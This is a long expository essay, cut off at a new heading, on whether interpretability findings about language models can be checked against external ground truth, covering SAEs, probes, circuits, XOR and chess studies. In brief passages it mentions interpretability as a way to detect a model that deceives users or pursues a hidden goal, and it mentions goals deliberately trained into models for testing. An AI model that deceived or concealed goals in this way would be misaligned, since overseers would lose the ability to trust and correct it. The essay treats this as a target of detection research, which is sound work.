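# Does Language-Model Interpretability Lack External Ground Truth?

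## The claim that language models cannot be checked against independent facts

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn their inputs into outputs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers use much the same tools on networks that process photographs, proteins, board games and ordinary text, but many of them think the findings are easier to check for some of these networks than for others. Biologists have measured proteins in the laboratory, so anyone can compare a finding about a protein model with those measurements. These researchers think no comparable independent facts exist for checking a finding about a language model.

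This claim matters in practice because developers would like to use interpretability findings to decide whether a language model is deceiving its users or pursuing an unintended goal.

### What researchers find inside a model

A language model predicts the next piece of text. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces a new token. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes how repeating this loop many times produces a sentence. Given "The capital of France is", the model should produce "Paris".

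A model's activations are the intermediate numbers that its layers compute. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, often as a direction. The explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. Suppose their activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the text is about cats. The arrow from zero to the point with those coordinates is a direction, and a researcher can measure how far the activations for any new text lie along it.

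A probe tests for a feature the researcher has chosen in advance. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses a small model that receives chess games as strings of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and predicts what comes next. To test whether the model's activations encode that a knight is on f3, a researcher collects activations from many positions, labels each position by whether a knight is on that square, and trains a simple classifier on some of them. If the classifier gets the remaining positions right, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

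A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no property chosen in advance. It is a second network, which rewrites each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a unit-length direction from a large learned dictionary, each coefficient $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero or positive, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the size of the coefficients, so only a few directions are used to reconstruct any one activation. These directions are the candidate features. Training does not assign meanings to the directions, so a person or, more recently, another language model labels each one after reading the inputs on which its coefficient is largest.

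A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with a behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary", and several groups have traced that choice to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another's. The evidence comes from interventions. In ablation, researchers replace a head's output with zero or its average and check whether "Mary" becomes less likely. In patching, the replacement comes from a different input. For example, a researcher might save an activation while the model processes "The capital of Italy is" and insert it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carried information about the country. Most successful explanations so far come from narrow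 tasks of this kind with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026).

### Ground truth, and a feature called "sarcasm"

Ground truth is an answer that people accept as correct and can score a finding against. It is external when people established it without looking inside the model they are studying.

Proteins are the standard example. Laboratories can determine a protein's three-dimensional shape by experiment, and curators record what biologists know about each part of the chain in databases such as Swiss-Prot. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used those records to compare SAE features from a protein model with 476 biological concepts across some 31 million amino acids. It counted a feature as matching a concept when its F1 score passed 0.5. (F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high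 only if the feature is active on most instances of the concept and on little else.) The curators wrote their annotations about the proteins without using the model.

Chess is an even clearer example. The model receives only the moves, not a picture of the board, but the rules determine the position after every move. A short program can replay the game and establish beyond dispute whether a knight is on f3.

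Suppose that an SAE feature in a language model activates most strongly on "Oh great, another meeting" and "Well, that went brilliantly", and a researcher labels it "sarcasm". That is a reasonable guess, but "mock praise after bad news" would fit the same examples, and so would "complaints about work" if enough of the sample were about offices. No one has a list of the features that a language model ought to contain, so the researcher cannot look up whether sarcasm is one of them.

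Real labels are no easier to check. Interpretability researchers once found a feature in a deliberately simple 512-neuron model that seemed to mean "God". According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, closer inspection later showed that such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to the label. More recently, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave a neuron a much more specific label, describing it as tracking the sense of righteousness that comes when a bargain purchase outperforms the expensive alternative. That label may well be right, but it is hard to think of an independent source to check it against.

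Cammarata's totals raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026 he estimated, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% had one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two percentages are not comparable. Better tools probably explain some of the rise, and a looser standard for "one meaning" probably explains some of the rest, but nobody can tell how much each contributed without an independent count of readable neurons.

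### Who makes the claim

Older versions of the complaint covered neural networks in general, including vision models. A stock example on AI alignment forums was a network that recognises cats. One interpretation method indicates that the network relies on ears and whiskers, while another indicates that it relies on eyes and tails. Both explanations sound plausible, and researchers have no independent source to show which is true.

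The contrast between language and other domains became clear with work on SAEs, which produce thousands of features that researchers need some way to evaluate. The usual wording of the claim comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who wrote that "we lack a ground-truth collection of interpretable features" that a good SAE should recover. They add that it is difficult to anticipate which features underlie what a model does. They therefore used board games as a middle case between toy data, where the experimenter chooses every feature, and natural language. Anyone can write down many properties of a chess or Othello position exactly, and the paper uses these properties to score SAEs. The networks in these experiments have the architecture of language models and predict the next token of a game transcript. The lack of ground truth therefore depends on whether the text is ordinary language or moves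 in a game, not on the type of network.

Goodfire, working on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, remarked in passing, "Unlike language modeling, scientific domains can often provide (approximately) ground truth data". In Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), the ground truth is an evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 bacterial species, in which the distance between two species reflects mutations in 120 marker genes. The team looked for directions in Evo 2's activations along which distances between species would match distances on the tree. For branches held back from the fitting, the two sets of distances correlated at about 0.9. A forum writer who studies models of gene activity in single cells argues more bluntly that a circuit in a language model corresponds to no objective external reality, whereas researchers can use decades of molecular biology to confirm or refute a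 circuit in a cell model.

People who work on language models mostly agree that there is a problem, though they describe it in different ways. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers from many of the field's main groups, treat the validation of explanations as unsolved and suggest tests on networks with a known ground truth as one way forward. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, judged the existing SAE benchmarks on language models too noisy to distinguish better designs from worse ones, so they generated artificial activations from features they had specified. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) then used one of these artificial models, with 16,384 known feature directions, to test whether popular benchmark scores track an SAE's true quality, a check it describes as "only possible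 on synthetic models". The check could not include one popular score, autointerp, because it grades written labels such as "sarcasm" and needs real text to do so.

Explanations of what each part of a circuit does also "often lack clear ground-truth", according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an AI agent that runs its own experiments on circuit parts and explains them. They therefore scored the agent against what human experts had published about six circuits, but the published accounts proved unreliable. For example, experts had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, as attending to the previous token. Across 150 examples of general text, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

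*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. The team could not tell what it meant when the error fell but stayed above zero. It now recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tests that can show that a researcher is wrong. In one of its examples, colleagues train a hidden goal into a model, so they know the correct answer before the investigation starts.

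Forum writers have argued over how far such tests can go. One side points out that the rest of machine learning has public benchmarks, where a single score can be enough to reject a bad idea, but that no benchmark measures whether a network's internals now make sense. It argues that interpretability researchers should therefore adopt the slower habits of natural science. It also cites an experiment that applied neuroscience's standard tools to a 6502 microprocessor and produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. The other side replied that engineers know exactly how a 6502 works, so researchers could likewise build networks with known insides and test their methods on those. The first side welcomed the idea but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a network in a realistic way do not know whether it learned the algorithm they expected. They can force an algorithm on it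 so that they know what it computes, but then it may no longer resemble a network that anyone would want to understand.

Another point raised in these discussions is that it is unclear what a ground truth for interpretability would look like. Checking a claimed car detector requires an exact account of what a car is. Toy problems such as modular addition (adding on a clock face) are easy to check because mathematicians have exact accounts of everything in them. Nobody has written such an account for "car", and "sarcasm" looks harder.

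### The argument in three premises

Few of these writers set the argument out in full. Written as premises, it runs:

1. Researchers can check findings about vision, protein and game models against facts that people established without the model.
2. Researchers cannot check findings about language models in this way.
3. A finding that nobody can check in this way deserves less confidence than one that somebody can.

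Therefore findings about language models deserve less confidence than findings about vision, protein and game models.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "findings" means the same thing throughout. "The activations encode the knight's position" and "the model uses this circuit to pick its move" are both findings, but a fact that settles the first may not settle the second. Ground truth can concern the input, the task or the mechanism, and the argument must refer to the same kind in its premises and its conclusion.

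For premise 1 to be true, the outside facts must be independent, meaning that they were established without using the model or method being tested. They must also have enough scope to cover a fair share of what researchers report, not only the part that happens to match a database. How large a share is enough is debatable, and the premise should include a figure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), an atlas of features from two single-cell models, reports no database annotation for 41 to 55% of those features. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) acknowledges that no ground truth exists for a genuinely novel finding, and tests its method on vision models by whether it rediscovers known concepts. A defender of premise 1 has to say whether success at rediscovery also counts as a check on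 novel findings.

Read strictly, premise 2 means that language offers no external ground truth, so a single good standard would refute it. Candidates include linguists' parse trees, the right answers to arithmetic problems, and the positions of cities in an atlas. The more careful reading is that such standards miss the findings people care about, or that competent judges disagree too much about the right answer. Defending that reading requires evidence about how much the standards cover and how often judges agree. The obstacle must also come from language, and some obstacles seem not to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an analysis that finds a component retrieving facts about Paris but cannot show whether this computation is sufficient or one of several that produce the answer together. A defender of premise 2 would have to explain why that difficulty is worse for a sentence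 about Paris than for a chess position.

Premise 3 concerns evidence in general, and it needs the qualification "other things being equal", because a heavily tested claim about a language model could easily deserve more trust than a casual one about a vision model. Even with that qualification, it requires that external ground truth provide something other tests cannot fully replace. One such test is to intervene on the model. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing the direction should stop the refusals, and a researcher can try it. Google DeepMind counts predictions of this sort as proper proxy tasks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability as general standards for the field, and none of the four families of methods it grades meets all three. SAEs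 fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while probes pass on reproducibility alone. A critic of premise 3 could argue that a method that met all three would not need external ground truth. A defender could reply that nobody knows how far to trust an intervention until it has given the right result in a case where the answer was already known, as a chemist trusts a new instrument only after running it on a sample of known composition.

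## Ground truth about the input, the task and the mechanism

When a network receives "47 + 36" and outputs "83", a researcher can be right or wrong about three different things. Ground truth about the input is whatever is true of what the network received. Here, 47 is odd, 36 is even and the units digits are 7 and 6. Ground truth about the task is the correct answer to every problem of this kind, and any procedure people know will produce it. For addition, that includes the school method of adding 7 and 6 to get 13, writing 3 and carrying 1. Ground truth about the mechanism is how this network arrived at 83.

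Anyone who can add knows the truth about the input and the task, but this doesn't tell them which mechanism the network uses. To add 47 and 36, the network could carry, as children do. It could round 47 up to 50, add 36 and subtract 3. It could also store the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and look up the one it needs. Each method always gives the right answer, so checking the network's answers on all 10,000 pairs would not reveal which one it uses.

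The distinction long predates today's networks. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) argued that scientists need to understand the nervous system at four nearly independent levels: the nature of a computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms that an algorithm uses, and the hardware. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of university course notes, illustrates the idea with a cash register. The theory of addition describes what the machine computes, the carrying rule describes its algorithm, and wires and transistors make up the rest.

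Networks that learn the same sums can compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock face with 59 hours, a task with only 3,481 possible pairs of numbers and a known answer for each. The two networks they studied most closely both learned to place the numbers around a circle. One then added angles, as when the hand of an ordinary clock moves three hours on from 10 to 1. The other found the point midway between the two numbers. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints fall on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the sum.

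The two methods, which the paper calls Clock and Pizza, give each candidate answer $c$ a different score for the inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores peak when $c$ is the correct sum, so a list of correct sums can't show which formula a network uses. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and barely indicates a direction. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network that uses midpoints, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

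### What "lacks ground truth" means for each

A claim that a domain lacks ground truth is incomplete unless it specifies what the ground truth would be about. For the chess model, the ground truth about the input is complete because the rules determine every position. There is also ground truth for the task, which is to predict the next move in a recorded game, because the record contains the move the player made. But there is no ground truth about the mechanism, because no rule book describes how the network gets from the earlier moves to its prediction.

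The same pattern as in chess holds when a language model completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. We know that John's name appears twice in the input and Mary's once, and that the right continuation is "Mary", but nobody can look up how the model finds that answer. So for this sentence, the claim that language models lack ground truth is true of the mechanism but not of the input or the task. "Oh great, another meeting" is a harder case, because readers may disagree about whether it is sarcastic, and then even the facts about the input are in doubt.

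Some of the usual comparisons between domains use "ground truth" in more than one sense. Goodfire's evolutionary tree is good evidence about how bacterial species are related, which is a fact about the input to its DNA model. It does not show how the model computes anything. The forum writer who preferred circuits in single-cell models to circuits in language models made a less careful comparison. Molecular biologists can confirm that one gene regulates another, but that is a fact about cells, and a model might predict gene activity well without using that relationship. Researchers know a mechanism in advance only when they planted it themselves, and they can do that in a language model too.

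### Scope, determinacy and independence

Even where a ground truth exists, it may be a poor standard to score findings against.

Scope is the share of a model's features or behaviours that the ground truth covers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and hard-coded each into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each algorithm covers everything its network does, so its scope is complete. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that it is difficult to write a step-by-step algorithm for predicting the next token, which is a language model's whole task. As a modest start, they compared GPT-2's internal representations during next-token prediction with those during a simpler task, naming parts of speech. The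 match was clearly better than average for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks, but most of what GPT-2 writes consists of other tokens.

Determinacy is whether competent judges and rival labelling schemes agree on the right answer. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, built problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. In each problem, the right next tactic (a command that advances the proof) is one exact string of text, so a program can mark every answer without judgement. The label of the "sarcasm" feature is far less determinate, because competent researchers could dispute it. Sheng and Fu point out a related difficulty with many natural-language tasks, which can mix vocabulary, grammar, formatting and several hidden skills. Nobody has settled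 what the separate parts of these tasks are.

A standard is independent if people set it without using the model or method under test, as with the rules of chess. Circuits that researchers discover are much less independent. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that what counts as a circuit depends on how a researcher divides up the network, selects connections and measures success. If one team's circuit becomes the answer key for another team's method, a high score may show only that the two teams made similar choices.

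A standard can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, the number of words in a sentence is determinate and independent, but it covers almost nothing people want to know about a language model.

### A network small enough to test every explanation

A standard can also be excellent in all three respects and still leave the mechanism open. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this with XOR ("exclusive or"), a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The complete truth about the task fits in four lines:

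| $A$ | $B$ | $A$ XOR $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute this function perfectly. They then asked whether explanations of the network are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means the evidence and criteria in use single out one explanation. An explanation had to specify an algorithm made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and where in the network each gate sits. Researchers usually search for such explanations in one of two ways, and this network was small enough for a computer to do both searches almost exhaustively.

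One strategy starts with the circuit. The computer takes each possible subnetwork, removes everything else and runs what is left on its own. Its circuit error is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network:

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbb{1}\big[S(x) = g(x)\big]$$

$X$ is the set of test inputs, $S(x)$ is the circuit's answer, $g(x)$ is the full network's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A circuit is perfect if its error is zero. The computer then works through each perfect circuit layer by layer, looking for a logic gate that fits each neuron. A gate fits if some threshold on the neuron's activation separates the cases where the gate should give 1 from those where it should give 0.

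The other strategy starts with an algorithm. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or in symbols $(A \lor B) \land \neg(A \land B)$. The researcher guesses which neurons hold the intermediate value $A \lor B$ and tests the guess by swapping. Suppose the network runs on (0, 1), where $A \lor B$ is 1. The researcher saves the activations of the chosen neurons and inserts them while the network runs on (0, 0). If the guess is right, the network should now behave as if $A \lor B$ were 1 while the inputs are still not both 1, and it should output 1 instead of 0. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

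$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{algorithm}(b, s) = \text{network}(b, s)\big]$$

The sum runs over every pair of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, which supplies the swapped value. XOR has $n = 4$ possible inputs, so a perfect score requires agreement on all 16 pairs.

These criteria do not single out one explanation. Together, the searches found more than 45,000 for a network that computes four answers. The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. For the algorithm search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms in this network. Both passed, and there were 159 ways to place them on neurons with perfect IIA, even after discarding redundant placements.

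Some of these explanations are closer to each other than the total suggests. In a second XOR network, the computer tried all 56 formulas of limited depth and found four that aligned perfectly with the network. Two of them were

$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big)$$

De Morgan's law, a standard rule of logic, turns one formula into the other. Both also map to the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed, so it is hard to see them as rival theories. The other two formulas form a similar pair, which differs from this one only by a redundant step.

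The circuit search has the same weakness. The paper lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in that network, and the first two differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron. Those two gates disagree only when both inputs are 0, which never happens when the circuit runs normally. So a fair part of the surplus may come from counting interpretations as different even when they match on every input that occurs in normal operation. But the 85 perfect circuits contain different sets of neurons and connections, so relabelling gates would not turn one into another.

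Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and training conditions to find out what affects the counts.

| Change | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | Median explanations rise from 38 to 910,000 | Median explanations rise from 8 to 3,700 |
| Network learns up to 4 gates at once, instead of 1 | Fewer explanations | Fewer explanations |
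| Training inputs include random noise | Average circuits fall from 52.3 to 28.6, but total interpretations rise from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Training continues to a very low error | No change once the error is below the loosest cutoff | Slightly fewer algorithms |

In the experiment on size, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of extra interpretations, which is mildly encouraging for large models that have to do many things with the same neurons. Beyond four gates, however, the trend was no longer statistically significant.

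None of these networks processes language. If the problem were peculiar to language models, it should not appear in a network that computes XOR.

It also appears in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of GPT-2 that could do the Mary-and-John task on their own, and added a penalty for reusing connections from a part they had already found. They found two parts, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96 connections and both chose the right name every time. The intact model may not use both, since a search this flexible may find a part that can do the task with everything else switched off but that GPT-2 doesn't normally use. The usual criteria cannot settle this, because both parts pass them.

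*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested something closer to what researchers report in practice. It used three small language models and two-step questions, such as one going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In 28 cases, this made the model rank the halfway answer (such as Simba) above the final one (Scar). He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff for confidence after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

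### Shared circuits in the Lean study

The Lean experiment shows how much can depend on the researcher even when the task is unambiguous. Sheng and Fu wrote nine kinds of proof problem. Four need a single rule of logic, such as proving "$p$ and $q$" from a proof of $p$ and a proof of $q$. The other five combine rules, such as proving "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" from proofs of $p$ and $q$, with no proof of $r$ available. To solve that problem, the model has to choose the left side of the "or" and then join the two proofs. The names and irrelevant premises vary at random, while the rules stay fixed. The researchers therefore know the correct answer to every problem and exactly which simpler skills it combines.

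They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters on these problems and compared an ordinary one with a sparse one, in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. Do the two models share a circuit? One way to check is to rank each model's attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections run through them, take the top ten from each model and calculate the overlap:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

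This measure is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they share nothing. The average was 0.666, which corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten. Most readers would take that as good evidence of a shared circuit.

But many heads had tied scores. The software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick heads with the same numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the models, circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average.

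Another comparison, which grouped connections by layer and type, gave an overlap of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. That still does not prove that the models work differently. Renumbering the heads within a layer does not change what a transformer computes, so two models could use the same method and have no head numbers in common. In one example the paper traces in detail, both models followed the same broad route from reading the premises to favouring the right tactic, but used different components.

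Other findings held up better. Some components belonged to the circuit for a combined problem but not to the circuits for the simpler problems it contains. Removing these components from the sparse model cut its accuracy on the combined problems from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the problem, while accuracy on the simpler problems stayed above 99%. This finding about the mechanism rests on an intervention, not a similarity score. For claims about circuits in general, Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which circuit they extracted, their threshold, how they broke ties and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

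### Whether rival explanations matter

One reply is that nobody needs a unique explanation. If an explanation predicts what a model will do and lets people control it, it may do no harm that other explanations exist. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in terms of different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

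Bayat Makou and colleagues found a case that fits this reply well. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a token from earlier in the text, using sets of tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections that appeared only in one set's circuit also helped with the other sets. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The tests did detect a real difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules using different components.

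The result does not hold for every set of circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers would have to check each time whether rival explanations are equivalent.

They would also have to decide which inputs to measure on. A network that has memorised every sum of two numbers below 100 behaves on those sums exactly like one that has learned to carry, but the two differ on three-digit numbers. Developers who want to know whether a model will deceive users in an untested situation have a similar problem, so it matters a great deal to them which of two explanations is true, even if both fit the tested cases equally well.

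Another reply is that stricter criteria would rule out the surplus explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and it would be odd to reject a completely different account because it needs one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and include a reason for each component left out. More demanding interventions could also help. The two output gates that disagree only when both inputs are 0 are indistinguishable in normal use, but a researcher could tell them apart by forcing both inputs to 0.

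He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that a strict criterion can rule out nearly all candidate circuits of a given size. They ran a model on one sentence of the Mary-and-John type and replaced the outputs of a few attention heads with those from a sentence with a different answer. A set of heads counts as sufficient if the model then ranks the other sentence's answer higher more than 90% of the time, and the circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set. They tested five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained from different random starting points. Each has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 possible pairs, of which exactly one was sufficient.

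This is a unique answer in a real language model, but only under the chosen criterion. With a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, some models need three heads. The test also covers only whole attention heads acting at the last token, and it leaves the rest of the model running. Chen and colleagues allowed any connections between components and switched off everything else, which is why they could find two nearly separate solutions to the same task. A strict criterion also doesn't make the mechanism predictable from the task. In tests by He and colleagues, three models from one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The one with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger models each need exactly three.

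Rival explanations may also be the same explanation at a coarser level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue this about Clock and Pizza in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. They found that both kinds of network do something similar but approximate. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct sum is the candidate the groups share. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that these networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

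If that is right, "adds the angles" and "averages the points" are competing answers at one level and two versions of the same answer at another. Sun and Toneva propose a way to measure such differences, in which two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They tested this on 600 networks built from their six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. On a scale where 1 means that two algorithms can't be told apart by their internal representations, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. Whether two sorting networks have "the same mechanism" therefore depends on how much detail the researcher wants in the answer.

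## How complete the ground truth is for vision, protein and game models

People have established facts about chess positions, proteins and photographs without looking inside a model. These facts partly support the argument's first premise, but the share of researchers' findings they cover varies widely by domain, and nearly all of them concern the input or the task. To learn about the network's mechanism, researchers in all three domains have had to experiment on the network itself.

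### Scoring features against a board

Game models have the most complete ground truth. Karvonen and colleagues define a board-state property as a yes-or-no fact about a position, such as whether a white knight stands on f3. Chess has 768 of these properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128, one for each disc color on each square. They trained sparse autoencoders on the sixth layer of a chess model and of an Othello model, then measured how well the features matched the properties.

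One of their two measures is coverage:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of properties, and $\phi_{i,t}$ counts feature $i$ as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For each property, the researchers find the feature and cutoff that detect it best and record the F1 score. Coverage is the average of these scores. F1 combines precision $P$ (of the positions where the feature is on, the share that have the property) with recall $R$ (of the positions that have the property, the share where the feature is on):

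$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the list contained only three properties, each true of 100 positions in a sample.

| Property | Positions where its best feature is on | Of these, positions with the property | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight on f3 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pawn on e4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Queen on h5 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

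Coverage would be (0.90 + 0.46 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.52.

The pawn on e4 gets a low score even though its feature is never active without it. The feature may be active only when there is also a pawn on d4. If several other features detected the e4 pawn in the remaining 70 positions, the SAE as a whole would always locate it, but coverage would not rise, because no single feature would detect it every time.

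Board reconstruction allows for this. Using 1,000 games, the researchers note which features have a precision of at least 0.95 for which properties. In 1,000 new games, they mark a property as present whenever any of its high-precision features is on. They then compare the board they get, $\hat{b}_t(x)$, with the real one, $b(x)$, and average over all test positions $D$:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \max_{t}\, F_1\big(\hat{b}_t(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

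In the toy example, the pawn features would put the pawn on e4 every time when used together. The knight feature would contribute nothing, because its precision is only 0.90.

The best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
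| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that the activations contain the position of nearly every piece, so either the SAEs missed some of these features, which would explain their lower coverage, or the models don't represent the board one square at a time. Narrowing the explanation to these two required knowing the true positions. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual measures, reconstruction error and sparsity, but the larger ones did better on coverage and board reconstruction, which also depend on knowing the true positions.

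Karvonen and colleagues caution that both measures are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. The rules of chess determine where the pieces are, but the researchers chose to look for properties such as "a knight on f3". They also scored strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned, which they chose using their own knowledge of chess and earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. A model might rely on a pattern of pawns that neither set of properties includes.

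Coverage also averages over properties rather than features, so an SAE could score a perfect 1 and still contain thousands of features that nobody can explain. This standard therefore covers all the pieces on the board, but we don't know how much of the model's contents it covers.

Even with a complete description of the board, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier test on Othello that looked for single features with both high precision and high recall. It found them for only 33 of 192 square states (64 squares that can each be black, white or empty). That looks much worse than a reconstruction score of 0.95, but much of the difference comes from what each test requires of a feature. Researchers also disagree about which tools to use, and knowing the true board doesn't settle this because both sides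 already agree on what the board is. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) prefers SAEs to linear probes for studying an Othello model, arguing that probes mainly pick up whatever helps with classification.

### Two correct descriptions of the same disc

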